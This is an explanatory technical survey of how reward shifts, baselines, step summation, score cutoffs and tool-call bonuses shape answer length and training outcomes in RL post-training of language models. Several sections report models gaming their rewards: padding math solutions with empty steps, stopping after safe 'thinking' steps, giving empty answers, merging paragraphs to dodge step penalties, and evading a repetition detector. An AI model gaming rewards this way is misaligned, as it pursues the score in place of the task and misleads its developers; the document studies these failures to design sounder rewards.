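Answers get longer in some GRPO training runs and shorter in others. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that models trained with GRPO often drift toward overlong reasoning, and proposes a method that shortens answers and often improves performance too. In the *NGRPO* tests, answers from models trained with ordinary GRPO became steadily shorter. Answer length probably depends on several influences, including the bias from dividing by length and which lengths tend to succeed on the task.

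### Training on only positive or only negative advantages

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) tested negative advantages more directly in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* They trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. A correctly formatted answer earned 0.1, and a correct expression earned another 0.9.

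Park and colleagues normally followed Liu and colleagues in leaving out the division by the standard deviation. When they restored it for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, answers lengthened faster and stayed longer. To find out why, they kept the division and trained two more versions, one with all negative advantages set to zero and the other with all positive advantages set to zero.

| Advantages used | Divided by the standard deviation | Response length |
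|---|---|---|
| All | No | Lower |
| All | Yes | Rises faster and stays higher |
| Positive only | Yes | Similar to the first row |
| Negative only | Yes | Similar to the second row |

Park and colleagues conclude that negative advantages alone caused the initial growth in response length. A weak model rarely solves a puzzle, so nearly all early scores are 0 or 0.1. They estimate that dividing such small differences by the standard deviation of the scores makes the advantages up to 20 times larger. The negative updates then greatly reduce the probability of every token in the low-scoring answers, including the end-of-sequence token. Once that token is unlikely enough, the model tends to keep writing after it has given its answer.

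The extra length in this case was therefore not extra reasoning. When a model becomes worse at ending its answers, their average length rises, and this can be mistaken for the model learning to reason for longer.

However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the advantages' sign from the effect of their average. GRPO's advantages sum to zero in each group, while those in the negative-only version have a negative sum, as they would if the baseline were too high. An offset applied equally to all answers would cancel on average, but this one affects only answers below the mean. The positive-only version has the opposite imbalance, so neither version behaves exactly like one half of ordinary GRPO.

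The growth in response length did not improve the small model's results. Its average accuracy at the end of training was 60% with division by the standard deviation and 85% without it. A model with 3 billion parameters did slightly better with the division, at 86% compared with 84%, so the harm may be limited to models that start out too weak to earn more than the formatting reward.

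## Summing scores over reasoning steps and turns

When a language model gets one score per answer, adding a constant to the reward has little effect on length because the model receives the constant only once. Developers can also score every reasoning step with a *process reward model*. The scores then add up over the answer, along with any constant they contain.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of step score. Some process reward models estimate whether a step is correct in itself. Others estimate its *value*, the probability that a solution containing it will reach the right answer. Either score can be a probability between 0 and 1. This range is suitable for comparing steps but causes problems when a training program adds the scores up.

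Ending an answer adds nothing to the total, just like a step that is certainly wrong and scores zero. Any other step raises the total, even if it is probably wrong. For example, five steps scored 0.9 total 4.5, and adding ten steps scored 0.2 raises the total to 6.5. If 0.5 were subtracted from every score, the five good steps would total 2.0, and adding the ten bad ones would lower the total to −1.0.

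Summing value scores also counts the same chance of success many times. If the chance of ending correctly is 90% at every step, a five-step solution scores 4.5 and a fifty-step solution scores 45, although the longer one is no more likely to be right.

### Padding in math solutions

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), Gao, Xu and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the problem. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, and tested it on MATH, a set of difficult math problems. The model received a reward for a correct final answer, plus the process reward model's score at the end of each step.

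To label steps for the process reward model, another language model completed the solution eight times from each step. A step was labeled correct if any completion reached the right answer. This rule can't distinguish useful steps from useless but harmless ones, because a pointless remark after a correct calculation doesn't prevent the model from reaching the right answer.

During training, the number of steps and the length of the answers grew significantly. Accuracy on MATH fell from 24.9% before training to 11.2% after one pass through the training data. On a problem that asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the model's first five steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98, but it then kept adding steps until some contained only a word or an emoji. A step containing only the word "nothing" scored 0.13, and two others near the end scored 0.12 and 0.20.

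The return for this answer was 146.42. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues gave 5 points for a correct answer. If that reward applied here, the answer must have had more than 140 steps, because no step can score above 1. At 0.15 per step, 34 nearly empty steps earn more than the 5 points for a correct answer.

They also tested two simple remedies, a length penalty and averaging over steps, by adding nonsense or repeated steps to a finished solution and recalculating its return. With the length penalty, padded solutions still scored higher than the original. A fixed penalty works only if it exceeds the reward for padding. With a penalty of 0.1, for example, a step scored 0.15 still adds 0.05 to the return. Dividing the total by the number of steps stops a constant from favoring longer or shorter solutions, since it raises every average equally. But the average still rises when the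 model repeats its best step, and solutions that repeated their last sentence often enough also scored higher than the original.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues propose two other rules. *Clip* replaces a step's score p with

min(p − η, 0),

where η is a threshold that the designer chooses. Subtracting η is a deliberate reward shift that moves the zero point from "certainly wrong" to "good enough". On its own, this shift would still let the model profit from repeating steps that score above η. Capping the result at zero removes that profit, so no extra step can raise the return.

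*Delta* gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step earns its full score, and the last step earns nothing because the reward for the final answer already covers it. For an answer with K steps, where K is at least 2, the process rewards total

(p₁ − p₂) + (p₂ − p₃) + … + (p_{K−2} − p_{K−1}) + p_{K−1} = p₁.

Every score except the first cancels, so the total can't exceed 1 however many steps the model writes.

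Suppose a solution has three steps scored 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, and the model can add two empty steps scored 0.2 each. With η = 0.8, Clip gives the five steps 0, −0.2, 0, −0.6 and −0.6. Delta gives them 0.3, −0.3, 0.7, 0.2 and 0. The table compares the totals before and after adding 1 to every score, excluding the reward for the final answer.

| Rule | Three steps | With two empty steps | Three steps, scores + 1 | With two empty steps, scores + 1 |
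|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.4 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 7.8 |
| Clip | −0.2 | −1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Under the plain sum, the shift increases the reward for padding. Under Clip, it pushes every score above the threshold η, so the process rewards carry no information. Subtracting 1 instead would give even a step originally scored 0.9 a reward of −0.9, and a long correct solution could then earn less than a quick guess. Moving η by the same amount as the scores cancels the shift. Under Delta, the constant appears once in the total for any answer with at least two steps.

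Delta still leaves a small incentive to continue, because PPO credits a token only with rewards that come after it. Delta's rewards from step k onward add up to p_k, so PPO in effect trains each step on its own score, much as an agent with a discount factor of 0 would learn. The exception is the last step, which gets no process reward. In the example, the third step gets credit for 0.9 if another step follows and for nothing if the answer ends there. Ending there would also raise the second step's reward by 0.9, which keeps the total the same, but the third step gets no credit for that increase. Adding 1 to every score would raise the incentive from 0.9 to 1.9. Applying Clip before Delta removes the incentive, because clipped scores are never positive.

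Gao and colleagues compared these rules on the MATH test set. They measured *greedy* accuracy, where the model always chooses the most likely token, and *sampling* accuracy, where it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Reward during training | Greedy accuracy | Sampling accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Final answer only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Plus summed step scores, first pass | 11.2% | 14.7% |
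| Plus normalized step scores, second pass | 29.7% | 27.1% |
| Plus normalized step scores, fifth pass | 12.4% | 12.8% |
| Plus Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Plus Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Plus Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Normalization only delayed the collapse. It typically shifts scores so that the average is zero, so the model can still increase its total score by repeating above-average steps.

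Clip and Delta clearly prevented the collapse, but there is weaker evidence that process rewards work better than a reward for the final answer. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding both rules changed greedy accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points. Sampling accuracy rose for all six, by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

### Scoring an answer by its worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sum of step scores with the minimum. Developers who use a process reward model to pick the best of several finished answers typically judge each answer by its lowest step score. Cheng and colleagues train the model that writes the answers toward the same measure. They credit each step up to and including the worst one with the worst step's score, and each later step with zero.

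Adding c to every score raises the minimum by c, whatever the length of the answer. Adding a step can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it. In the earlier example, the three-step solution has a minimum of 0.6, and adding the two empty steps lowers it to 0.2.

To avoid rewriting their training program, Cheng and colleagues change the scores and let the program sum them as usual. They multiply each score r_i by the weight

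w_i = e^(−r_i/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−r_n/T)),

where n is the number of steps and T is a setting called the temperature. The weights sum to one, and lower scores get more weight. As T approaches zero, the worst step gets all the weight and the sum approaches the minimum. A constant added to every score cancels in the weights, so the weighted sum rises by exactly that constant at any temperature.

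One of their training examples shows how the two rules differ. Their process reward model, which gives wrong steps negative scores, scored three steps of preliminary thinking at 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, and six solution steps at 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. Under summation, the rewards from each thinking step onward total 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the totals from each solution step onward are all negative. Training therefore makes the thinking more likely and the solving less likely. Under the minimum, every step gets a negative return (between −0.05 and −0.32 at T = 1), so all nine become less likely.

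Cheng and colleagues call the resulting failure "only thinking, not solving". In one answer, the model listed seven steps for simplifying a trigonometric expression but never calculated anything. Gao and colleagues saw padding instead, probably because the two reward models have different zero points. When scores are never negative, extra steps raise the total, but when wrong steps score below zero, the model does better by writing safe steps and stopping before the risky ones.

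### Results with the minimum

In training runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, both versions that used the sum collapsed at step 25. By step 80, their average accuracy on five math benchmarks was around 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. Training with the minimum reached 49.3% with process rewards alone, and 53.3% when a tenth of the training problems also had a reward for a correct final answer. Training with only final-answer rewards, on all problems, reached 48.3%.

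Most of the combined method's lead comes from AMC23, where it scored 82.5% and the other two methods scored 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, all three methods average between 45.3% and 46.0%. The clearer benefit is faster training, since methods with process rewards needed only about 30% of the steps to match the accuracy of training on final answers.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites this work for the claim that summation is a primary cause of such failures. The collapse under summation supports the claim, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because sums over many steps are also much larger than minimums and can produce larger updates.

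Taking the minimum doesn't remove the incentive to stop early either. In the nine-step example, stopping after the three thinking steps would raise the sum from 2.54 to 2.71 and the minimum by more, from −0.70 to 0.75. Taking the minimum does protect the model during learning, because thinking that leads to wrong steps gets a negative return.

A model trained on process rewards alone eventually learned this. At about training step 270, it began to give empty answers or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you." Cheng and colleagues call this the "0 step" failure and attribute it to the design of the process reward model, which reads only the text so far and therefore gives a harmless opening a high score even when nothing follows. They consider the failure inevitable with this kind of reward model unless training also rewards correct final answers.

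Scoring a solution by its lowest step score makes that blind spot more damaging, because each added step is another chance to lower the score. If each step of an honest solution independently has a 10% chance of a bad score, a ten-step solution has only about a 35% chance of avoiding any bad scores. A response that contains only a polite remark can keep its high score because no later step can lower it.

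Taking the minimum also doesn't penalize repetition, since repeating an acceptable step leaves the minimum unchanged. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards and combined them with rewards for correct answers. Training collapsed at step 365, a few steps after the program that checks answers started accepting long, highly repetitive responses as correct. Detecting such responses and treating them as wrong didn't help much, because the model learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

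### The fixed zero after the worst step

Adding a constant changes the minimum by the same amount for every answer, but it can still affect training because later steps receive zero. Suppose the first two steps score 0.9 and 0.3, and the third scores either 0.8 or 0.1.

| Third step's score | Minimum | Return for the third step | Minimum, scores − 1 | Return for the third step, scores − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
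| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

With positive scores, the bad third step gets a higher return than the good one. The bad step becomes the new lowest-scoring step and gets 0.1, while the good step comes after the lowest-scoring step and gets zero. Subtracting 1 from every score restores the right order. Cheng and colleagues' rule therefore depends on their reward model giving negative scores to wrong steps. If the scores were plain probabilities, the rule could encourage a model that has made one mistake to make a worse one.

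### What counts as a step

Subtracting a baseline can also penalize or reward steps by accident. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting the average process reward per step, which they calculated from other answers to the same problem. This is a reward shift, so its total effect grows with the number of steps. Suppose the average is 0.2 and two answers, one with two steps and one with six, each have process rewards totaling 0.6. After the subtraction, the two-step answer's total is 0.2 and the six-step answer's is −0.6.

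The model responded by leaving out blank lines, which the program treated as the start of new steps, so everything it wrote counted as one step with a very large number of tokens. Cheng and colleagues call this the "1 step" failure. They avoided it by averaging over token positions up to the maximum answer length, which is the same for every answer.

In *Beyond Token Length*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025) penalize extra steps to shorten overlong reasoning. They count paragraphs as steps, sample four answers to each problem and find the correct answer with the fewest steps. Each step beyond that number lowers the score by 0.01. If the shortest correct answer has 10 steps, a correct answer with 30 steps scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A wrong answer with 5 steps scores 0 and gets no bonus for being short.

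On 30 competition problems, the method reduced token use by 69.7% for a model with 7 billion parameters, while accuracy remained competitive with other methods. The model first removed redundant steps. Later it began to merge several steps into one paragraph, which lowered the penalty without removing any reasoning. Wu and colleagues therefore stop training once answers no longer get shorter.

### Turns in conversations and searches

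The same arithmetic applies when a language model works in *turns*, each made up of a message or a *tool call* (a request to another program, such as a search engine) and the response to it. Suppose a support assistant earns a helpfulness score between 0 and 1 for each reply. Solving a problem in two replies scored 0.9 each earns 1.8, while dragging it out over six replies scored 0.5 each earns 3.0. Subtracting 0.6 from each reply's score makes the totals 0.6 and −0.6.

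Giving the total reward at the end doesn't remove the incentive to change episode length. In *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compare per-turn rewards with a *delayed* reward equal to their sum, and note that both give the same return. Subtracting the group mean in GRPO doesn't help, because the same amount is subtracted from every episode's return. If a designer adds c to each turn's reward, a six-turn episode still gains 4c more than a two-turn episode in the same group.

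Wei and colleagues propose a version of GRPO that avoids this by comparing different actions taken from the same state at the same turn, so a constant in that turn's reward cancels. But the method requires every episode in a group to have the same number of turns, and the number of episodes grows exponentially with the number of turns. With eight samples per turn, four turns require 8³ = 512 episodes.

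The method was tested on trivia questions, with one turn for searching Wikipedia and one for answering. A model rewarded only at the end finished with zero for both tool use and correct answers. With the delayed reward, 33% of answers matched the correct one exactly, compared with 50% with turn-by-turn credit. The number of turns was fixed, and the delayed and turn-by-turn settings have the same returns, so the improvement is mainly a learning effect.

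### Bonuses and penalties for tool calls

Several experiments from 2026 show that small changes in a reward can strongly affect the number of tool calls. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that use tools to answer questions about images. Rewarding every tool call, useful or not, led to very high call rates and many redundant actions. Rewarding only calls that contributed to the answer led to relatively few calls.

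The complete method used tool rewards in the first stage of training and removed them in the second. In the second stage, the model still made about three to five tool calls per question, while a model trained only on accuracy made about one. The difference comes from what the model learned in the first stage, so removing a bonus doesn't necessarily undo the behavior it produced.

More calls don't guarantee much better answers. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), ordinary training drove tool use toward zero even as accuracy improved. A bonus for tool use raised the share of attempts with at least one call from about 20% to 100%, but accuracy on a test of spatial reasoning increased only modestly, to 59.9%. The same work limits calls with the penalty

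min(N − n, 0),

where n is the number of calls and N is the number allowed. If N is 5, five calls cost nothing and eight cost 3. Like Clip, the penalty has a threshold and can never become a bonus.

A reward for clean tool use can also discourage tool calls altogether. *S1-VL* (2026) trained a model for scientific questions with images and accidentally gave a perfect tool score to answers that used no tools. The model stopped calling them. *S1-VL* then removed that reward and added a bonus for making at least one call, after which the model no longer settled on answering without tools. The model earns this bonus only once, so the bonus gives it no reason to make a second call.

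Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, list needless tool calls and failure to finish among the problems that reward designs can cause. They train a model to answer chemistry questions that need 3.15 tool calls on average, within a limit of 16 turns. One of their rewards measures *recall*, the share of the required tools that the model used, so extra calls don't lower it. Another, *F1*, combines recall with *precision*, the share of the model's calls that were required. If the model makes the three calls a question requires plus 15 others, recall is still 1, but precision is 3/18 and F1 is 0.29. Extra calls therefore lower the F1 reward, even though it contains no explicit penalty per call.

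A designer who wants feedback on every turn can reward progress instead of activity. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes a reward for search agents based on how much closer each round brings the retrieved documents to the evidence needed, minus a penalty for overlap with earlier rounds. Suppose three rounds gain 0.5, 0.3 and 0, and the third is penalized 0.2 for repeating an earlier search. The agent does best to stop after the second round. Adding 0.3 to each round's reward would raise the third round's total to 0.1, giving the agent an incentive to continue.

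Penalties can shorten episodes by helping an agent succeed, as well as by lowering its total reward when it delays. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), two copies of a small language model learned to play the same games with PPO, one with a penalty and one without. On two sets of 128 test episodes, the penalized agent took 30.3 and 32.1 actions per episode, compared with 33.8 and 34.4 for the other. It also repeated fewer observations and attempted fewer actions whose preconditions it hadn't met. The paper attributes the shorter episodes during training partly to more frequent success. Each setting had only one run, so part of the difference of two to four actions could be due to chance.

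## Reward thresholds for filtering training data

In *filtered training*, a language model writes several answers to each prompt, and a reward model or a checking program scores them. The language model then trains to imitate only the answers that score above a cutoff τ. This method doesn't add up scores over steps. Developers can repeat the cycle with the improved model. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) describes this kind of training as common in the later stages of a model's development.

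If a designer adds c to every score, an answer with an original score of r passes the cutoff τ when r + c > τ, or r > τ − c, which has the same effect as lowering the cutoff by c. For example, a cutoff of 0.8 keeps one of three answers scored 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, but keeps two after the designer adds 0.3. The shift changes which answers the model copies, but it doesn't act through episode length because each answer still gets a single score.

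The exact cutoff matters little when the scores have a natural gap. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) filters solutions to math and programming problems by a binary score. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, any cutoff between 0 and 1 keeps the same answers. Scores from reward models fitted to comparisons have no such gap, and their zero point is arbitrary.

### Fixed cutoffs and rankings

If the same constant c is added to every reward, moving the cutoff by c cancels the shift. But comparisons between answers to the same prompt allow rewards to shift by a different constant for each prompt, and no single cutoff can cancel those shifts. In this invented example, two prompts have four answers each and the cutoff is 0.5.

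| | Scores | Kept by the cutoff | Best quarter for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | −1, 0, 1, 2 | Two answers | Last answer |
| Prompt 2 | −1, 0, 1, 2 | Two answers | Last answer |
| Prompt 1, scores + 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | All four | Last answer |
| Prompt 2, scores − 3 | −4, −3, −2, −1 | None | Last answer |

After the shift, the model imitates even the worst answer to prompt 1 and learns nothing about prompt 2. Keeping the best quarter of all eight answers wouldn't help, because the two highest shifted scores both belong to prompt 1. Only ranking the answers to each prompt separately removes the effect of the constants.

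Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, use a cutoff that rises during training. They tested the method on machine translation, where the model first generates many translations, then trains on them in several rounds, each using a smaller, higher-scoring part of the data. They normalized the scores to between 0 and 1 and took cutoffs from the sequence 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. They also required the first cutoff that removes anything to exceed the average score in the dataset. Adding one constant to all raw scores before repeating these steps should leave the filter unchanged, but the steps don't remove constants that differ between prompts.

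This may matter less in translation, where developers often design scoring models to rate translations of different sentences on one scale. Even then, a high cutoff favors sentences that are easy to translate.

On a German-to-English test, a model trained to imitate the original data had an average reward-model score of 70.9 out of 100. Adding all the generated translations to the training data raised the score to 71.9, and four rounds of training with rising score cutoffs raised it to 77.8. A second batch of translations and three more rounds brought it to 83.1. A stricter cutoff also selects for errors in the reward model's scoring. Human raters preferred the models trained on filtered data to the original, but they ranked them differently from the reward model and favored those trained on only one batch.

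Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, instead sample K answers to each prompt and train on the one with the highest score. They note that this depends on rankings rather than absolute scores. They rank answers separately for each prompt, partly because reward models learn from comparisons within a prompt. Adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores therefore does not change which answer they select. Gulcehre and colleagues describe *RAFT* differently, as keeping a fixed share of the current samples.

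If all K answers are wrong, ranking still keeps one for the model to imitate, whereas a cutoff on correctness would reject them all. Neither rule distinguishes a reliable method from a lucky guess, so *Don't lie to your friends* looks for sequences of actions that reliably earn good rewards before choosing an example of each to imitate. *ReST-RL* (2025) moves further from imitation by using scores to select partial solutions, having the model write new completions for them, and training on those completions with reinforcement learning.

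### Stricter cutoffs and longer answers

If the score rises with length, a stricter cutoff selects longer answers. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer and another point for every 200 tokens. The dataset has one correct and one wrong answer at each of four lengths: 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens.

| Cutoff | Answers kept | Average length of kept answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 250 |
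| 1.2 | 6 | 283 |
| 1.7 | 4 | 325 |
| 2.2 | 2 | 350 |
| 2.7 | 1 | 400 |

At a cutoff of 1.7, the filter keeps a wrong answer of 400 tokens, which scores 2, and drops a correct one of 100 tokens, which scores 1.5. Subtracting 0.5 from every score has the same effect as raising the cutoff to 2.2, and it increases the average length of the training answers from 325 to 350 tokens. A negative shift leads to longer answers here, although it usually shortens episodes when rewards add up over steps.

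Ranking answers within each prompt removes the effect of the constant but not the preference for length. The highest-ranked of these eight answers is still the correct one with 400 tokens.

### Removing prompts with uniform results

*DAPO* (2025) describes a training system for language models that filters prompts instead of answers. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the system discards the group if all of them are correct or all are wrong. It keeps sampling until the batch is full. Answers in the discarded groups would have zero advantage under GRPO, so the filter removes no direct learning signal and fills the batch with prompts that provide one. Adding a constant to the scores doesn't change which groups are all correct or all wrong.

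The filter does affect which problems the model practices. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G answers contains both correct and wrong ones with probability

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ.

If each answer has probability p of being correct, the chance that 16 answers include both correct and incorrect ones, so that the filter keeps the problem, is almost 1 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.15 at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that this filter biases training toward problems of medium difficulty, and proposes sampling more answers to hard problems instead. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps the filter but gives extra weight to the rare correct answers to hard problems. Other developers filter once, before training. In *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2025) removed problems that an existing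 model solved too often or never, leaving 90,000.

Removing easy problems can make answers look longer during training even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose half the problems are easy and take 200 tokens, and half are hard and take 800. The average answer is 500 tokens long. If the filter removes three quarters of the easy problems, the average rises to 680.

*NGRPO* gives this explanation for why answers grew longer in its own training runs and in those with the *DAPO* method. On test problems, which weren't filtered, the *DAPO* model's answers steadily became shorter. The *DAPO* method also removes the hardest problems, which should make answers in training shorter. But the trained models solved about 76% of the test problems from MATH at the first attempt, so in training on that dataset, groups with only correct answers were probably more common than groups with only wrong ones. The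 contrast between training and test lengths supports the explanation, although *NGRPO* doesn't measure how much of the growth comes from the choice of problems.

### From filters to weights

Filtering is a special case of weighting answers by reward. Weighted training uses the policy-gradient update w × ∇ log π(y | x), where the weight w replaces the score minus the baseline and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. A filter sets w to 1 above the cutoff and 0 below it. Using the raw reward as the weight trains the model to imitate every answer with a positive score, higher-scoring ones more strongly, and to suppress every answer with a negative score.

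Suppose a fixed dataset contains two answers to a prompt equally often, with scores of 1 and 3. A model trained with these scores as weights learns to give the answers with probabilities of 25% and 75%. If the designer adds 10 to both scores, the probabilities become nearly equal, at 46% and 54%. If the designer instead subtracts 2 from the original scores, they become −1 and 1, and the model is trained to avoid the first answer instead of imitating it.

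*NGRPO* discusses a method with fixed weights of 0.1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. Adding 1 to both would give 1.1 and 0, which is the same as ordinary filtering except for scale. Training could collapse with the original weights, and the risk increased as the negative weight grew relative to the positive one.

The *NGRPO* experiments also varied the score of the imaginary answer added to each group, which changes the reference value. On a measure that combines results over 1 to 256 attempts at AIME 2025 problems, the model reached 31.3 when the imaginary answer had the highest possible score, 30.4 with a medium score and 29.1 with the lowest. Adding two imaginary answers with the highest score gave 31.0 and adding four gave 28.9, so a higher reference value helped only up to a point.

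### Answers from an older model

The effect of adding a constant to every answer's weight averages out when a model trains on many of its own fresh answers, but not necessarily when it trains on only a few. If the only sample is a correct answer with a score of 1, training reinforces it, but if the designer subtracts 2 from every score, the answer's weight becomes -1 and training suppresses it.

The constant has a lasting effect in *off-policy* training, where the answers come from a different policy, often an older version of the model. Developers accept this because generating and scoring new answers for every update is slow. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study a simple version in which a sampling policy μ supplies the answers and each has a weight of r(y) − V. Adding c to every reward is the same as lowering the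 baseline V by c. It adds

c × (average of ∇ log π(y) over answers from μ)

to the update, and this average is the direction for imitating μ. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) likewise interprets a lower baseline as an added incentive to imitate the older model.

Arnal and colleagues calculate where training ends for a policy that can set each answer's probability separately. If V is below the sampling policy's average reward, written Vᵘ here, the final probability of answer y is

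max(μ(y)(r(y) − V) − t, 0) / (Vᵘ − V),

where t is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose μ gives a wrong answer 50% of the time, one correct answer 30% and another correct answer 20%, with rewards of 0, 1 and 1. The average reward is then 0.5.

| Baseline V | Wrong answer | Common correct answer | Rare correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
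| 0.4 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When the baseline V is 0, the policy learns to give the correct answers in the proportions in which they occur, as it would with a filter. If V is lower, the policy still sometimes gives the wrong answer. Raising V above 0 makes the policy concentrate on the common correct answer, and the rare one disappears once V reaches the average reward. Later rounds could not then recover the rare answer, even if it were slightly better than the common one.

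Arnal and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The answers came from a model that they replaced only once every 250 steps. All seven runs with the group average as the baseline collapsed, but lowering the baseline by 0.1 made training more stable. Training accuracy generally improved as the baseline approached the group average from below, so a much lower baseline would have slowed progress.

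Lowering the baseline below the group average gives every answer in a uniform group a positive weight, even when all the answers are wrong. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives the weights for a group in which a share p of answers is correct, rewards are 1 or 0, and the baseline is the group average plus δ. Correct answers get 1 − p − δ and wrong ones get −(p + δ). If δ is −0.1 and every answer is wrong, each gets a weight of +0.1. Training then slightly reinforces failures on problems the model never solves, whereas *NGRPO* suppresses them and the *DAPO* filter ignores them.

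*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) argues that a baseline alone can generally guarantee stability only if the designer lowers it to the smallest reward. No answer then has a negative weight, so the model can't learn from failures.

*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) gives a more favorable account for training that penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model. Under the best policy for that objective, an answer's score minus its drift penalty is the same for every answer to a given prompt. If the baseline equals this shared value, all weights are zero at the best policy, so training leaves that policy unchanged, whichever policy supplied the answers. Lowering the baseline adds a pull toward the sampling policy.

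Cao and colleagues interpret this pull as pessimism about answers that the data hardly cover. It lets them guarantee that, given enough prompts, the model does nearly as well as any policy the data cover. Without the pull, their guarantee requires the data to cover every policy the model could learn. Their shift shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n prompts, so the resulting error also becomes small. Their analysis requires the drift penalty, so it doesn't directly explain the experiments of Arnal and colleagues, who studied the method without one.

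### Reference values from good and bad labels

Some methods train on single answers that people have labeled good or bad, without a separate reward model. They treat the change in an answer's probability as its score:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Here π_ref is the reference model and β is a positive constant. A score above zero means the answer has become more likely than it was under the reference model. Judging whether a good answer's score is high enough still requires a reference value.

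Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses the model's average drift from the reference model, or β times the KL divergence. Calling this value z, and giving both labels equal weight, the losses are

good answer: 1 − sigmoid(r − z)

bad answer: 1 − sigmoid(z − r),

where sigmoid(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u). To save time, KTO estimates z by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch, and replaces a negative estimate with zero.

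Changing z affects how strongly an answer influences training, but a good answer always becomes more likely and a bad one less likely. The strength is proportional to s(1 − s), where s = sigmoid(r − z). For a good answer with a score of r = 2, this is 0.25 if z = 2 but only 0.10 if z = 0, because the method then treats the answer as already learned.

Binary Classifier Optimization, which Seungjae Jung and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains the model as a classifier that gives an answer with score r a probability of sigmoid(r − δ) of being labeled good. The reference value δ is halfway between the average score of good answers and that of bad ones. If 90 good answers average 2 and 10 bad ones average −1, δ is 0.5. The average of all 100 scores would be 1.7 and would depend on how many answers of each kind people labeled.

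The midpoint also brings the classifier closer to learning from comparisons. For a good answer with score g and a bad one with score b, the classifier's combined loss is the logarithm of

1 + e^−(g − b) + e^−(g − δ) + e^(b − δ).

The loss for a direct comparison is the logarithm of the sum of the first two terms. Setting δ = (g + b)/2 minimizes the sum of the other two terms, which is then 2e^(−(g − b)/2) and depends only on the difference between the scores. With g = 5 and b = 3, those two terms add up to 0.74 at the midpoint but about 20 at δ = 0.

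Neither method can correct a badly chosen boundary between good and bad answers, because the labels determine which answers become more likely. If a developer labels answers by applying a fixed cutoff to a reward model's scores, prompt-specific constants in those scores can again cause every answer to one prompt to be labeled good and every answer to another to be labeled bad.

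## Adding several reward models together

Developers often judge an answer on more than one criterion, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, with a separate reward model for each. Wang and colleagues describe a weighted sum as the most common way to combine the scores. Each reward model trained on comparisons can add its own arbitrary constant to all its scores for a prompt. These constants are harmless in a weighted sum as long as each model scores every answer exactly once.

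Suppose a helpfulness model has a weight of 0.6 and a harmlessness model has a weight of 0.4, and constants of 5 and −10 are added to their respective scores for every answer to some prompt. Each answer's combined score then changes by 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1. This doesn't change the ranking of the answers or the best policy under a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The scales of the scores still matter, since doubling all the harmlessness scores has the same effect as doubling their weight.

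### When the constants stop canceling

The constants matter again if the program adds up scores for every reasoning step, because they are then added more times for longer answers. If the two models' constants are 0.3 and −0.1 and both have a weight of 1, the constants add 0.2 per step, so a twenty-step answer gains 3 points more from them than a five-step one.

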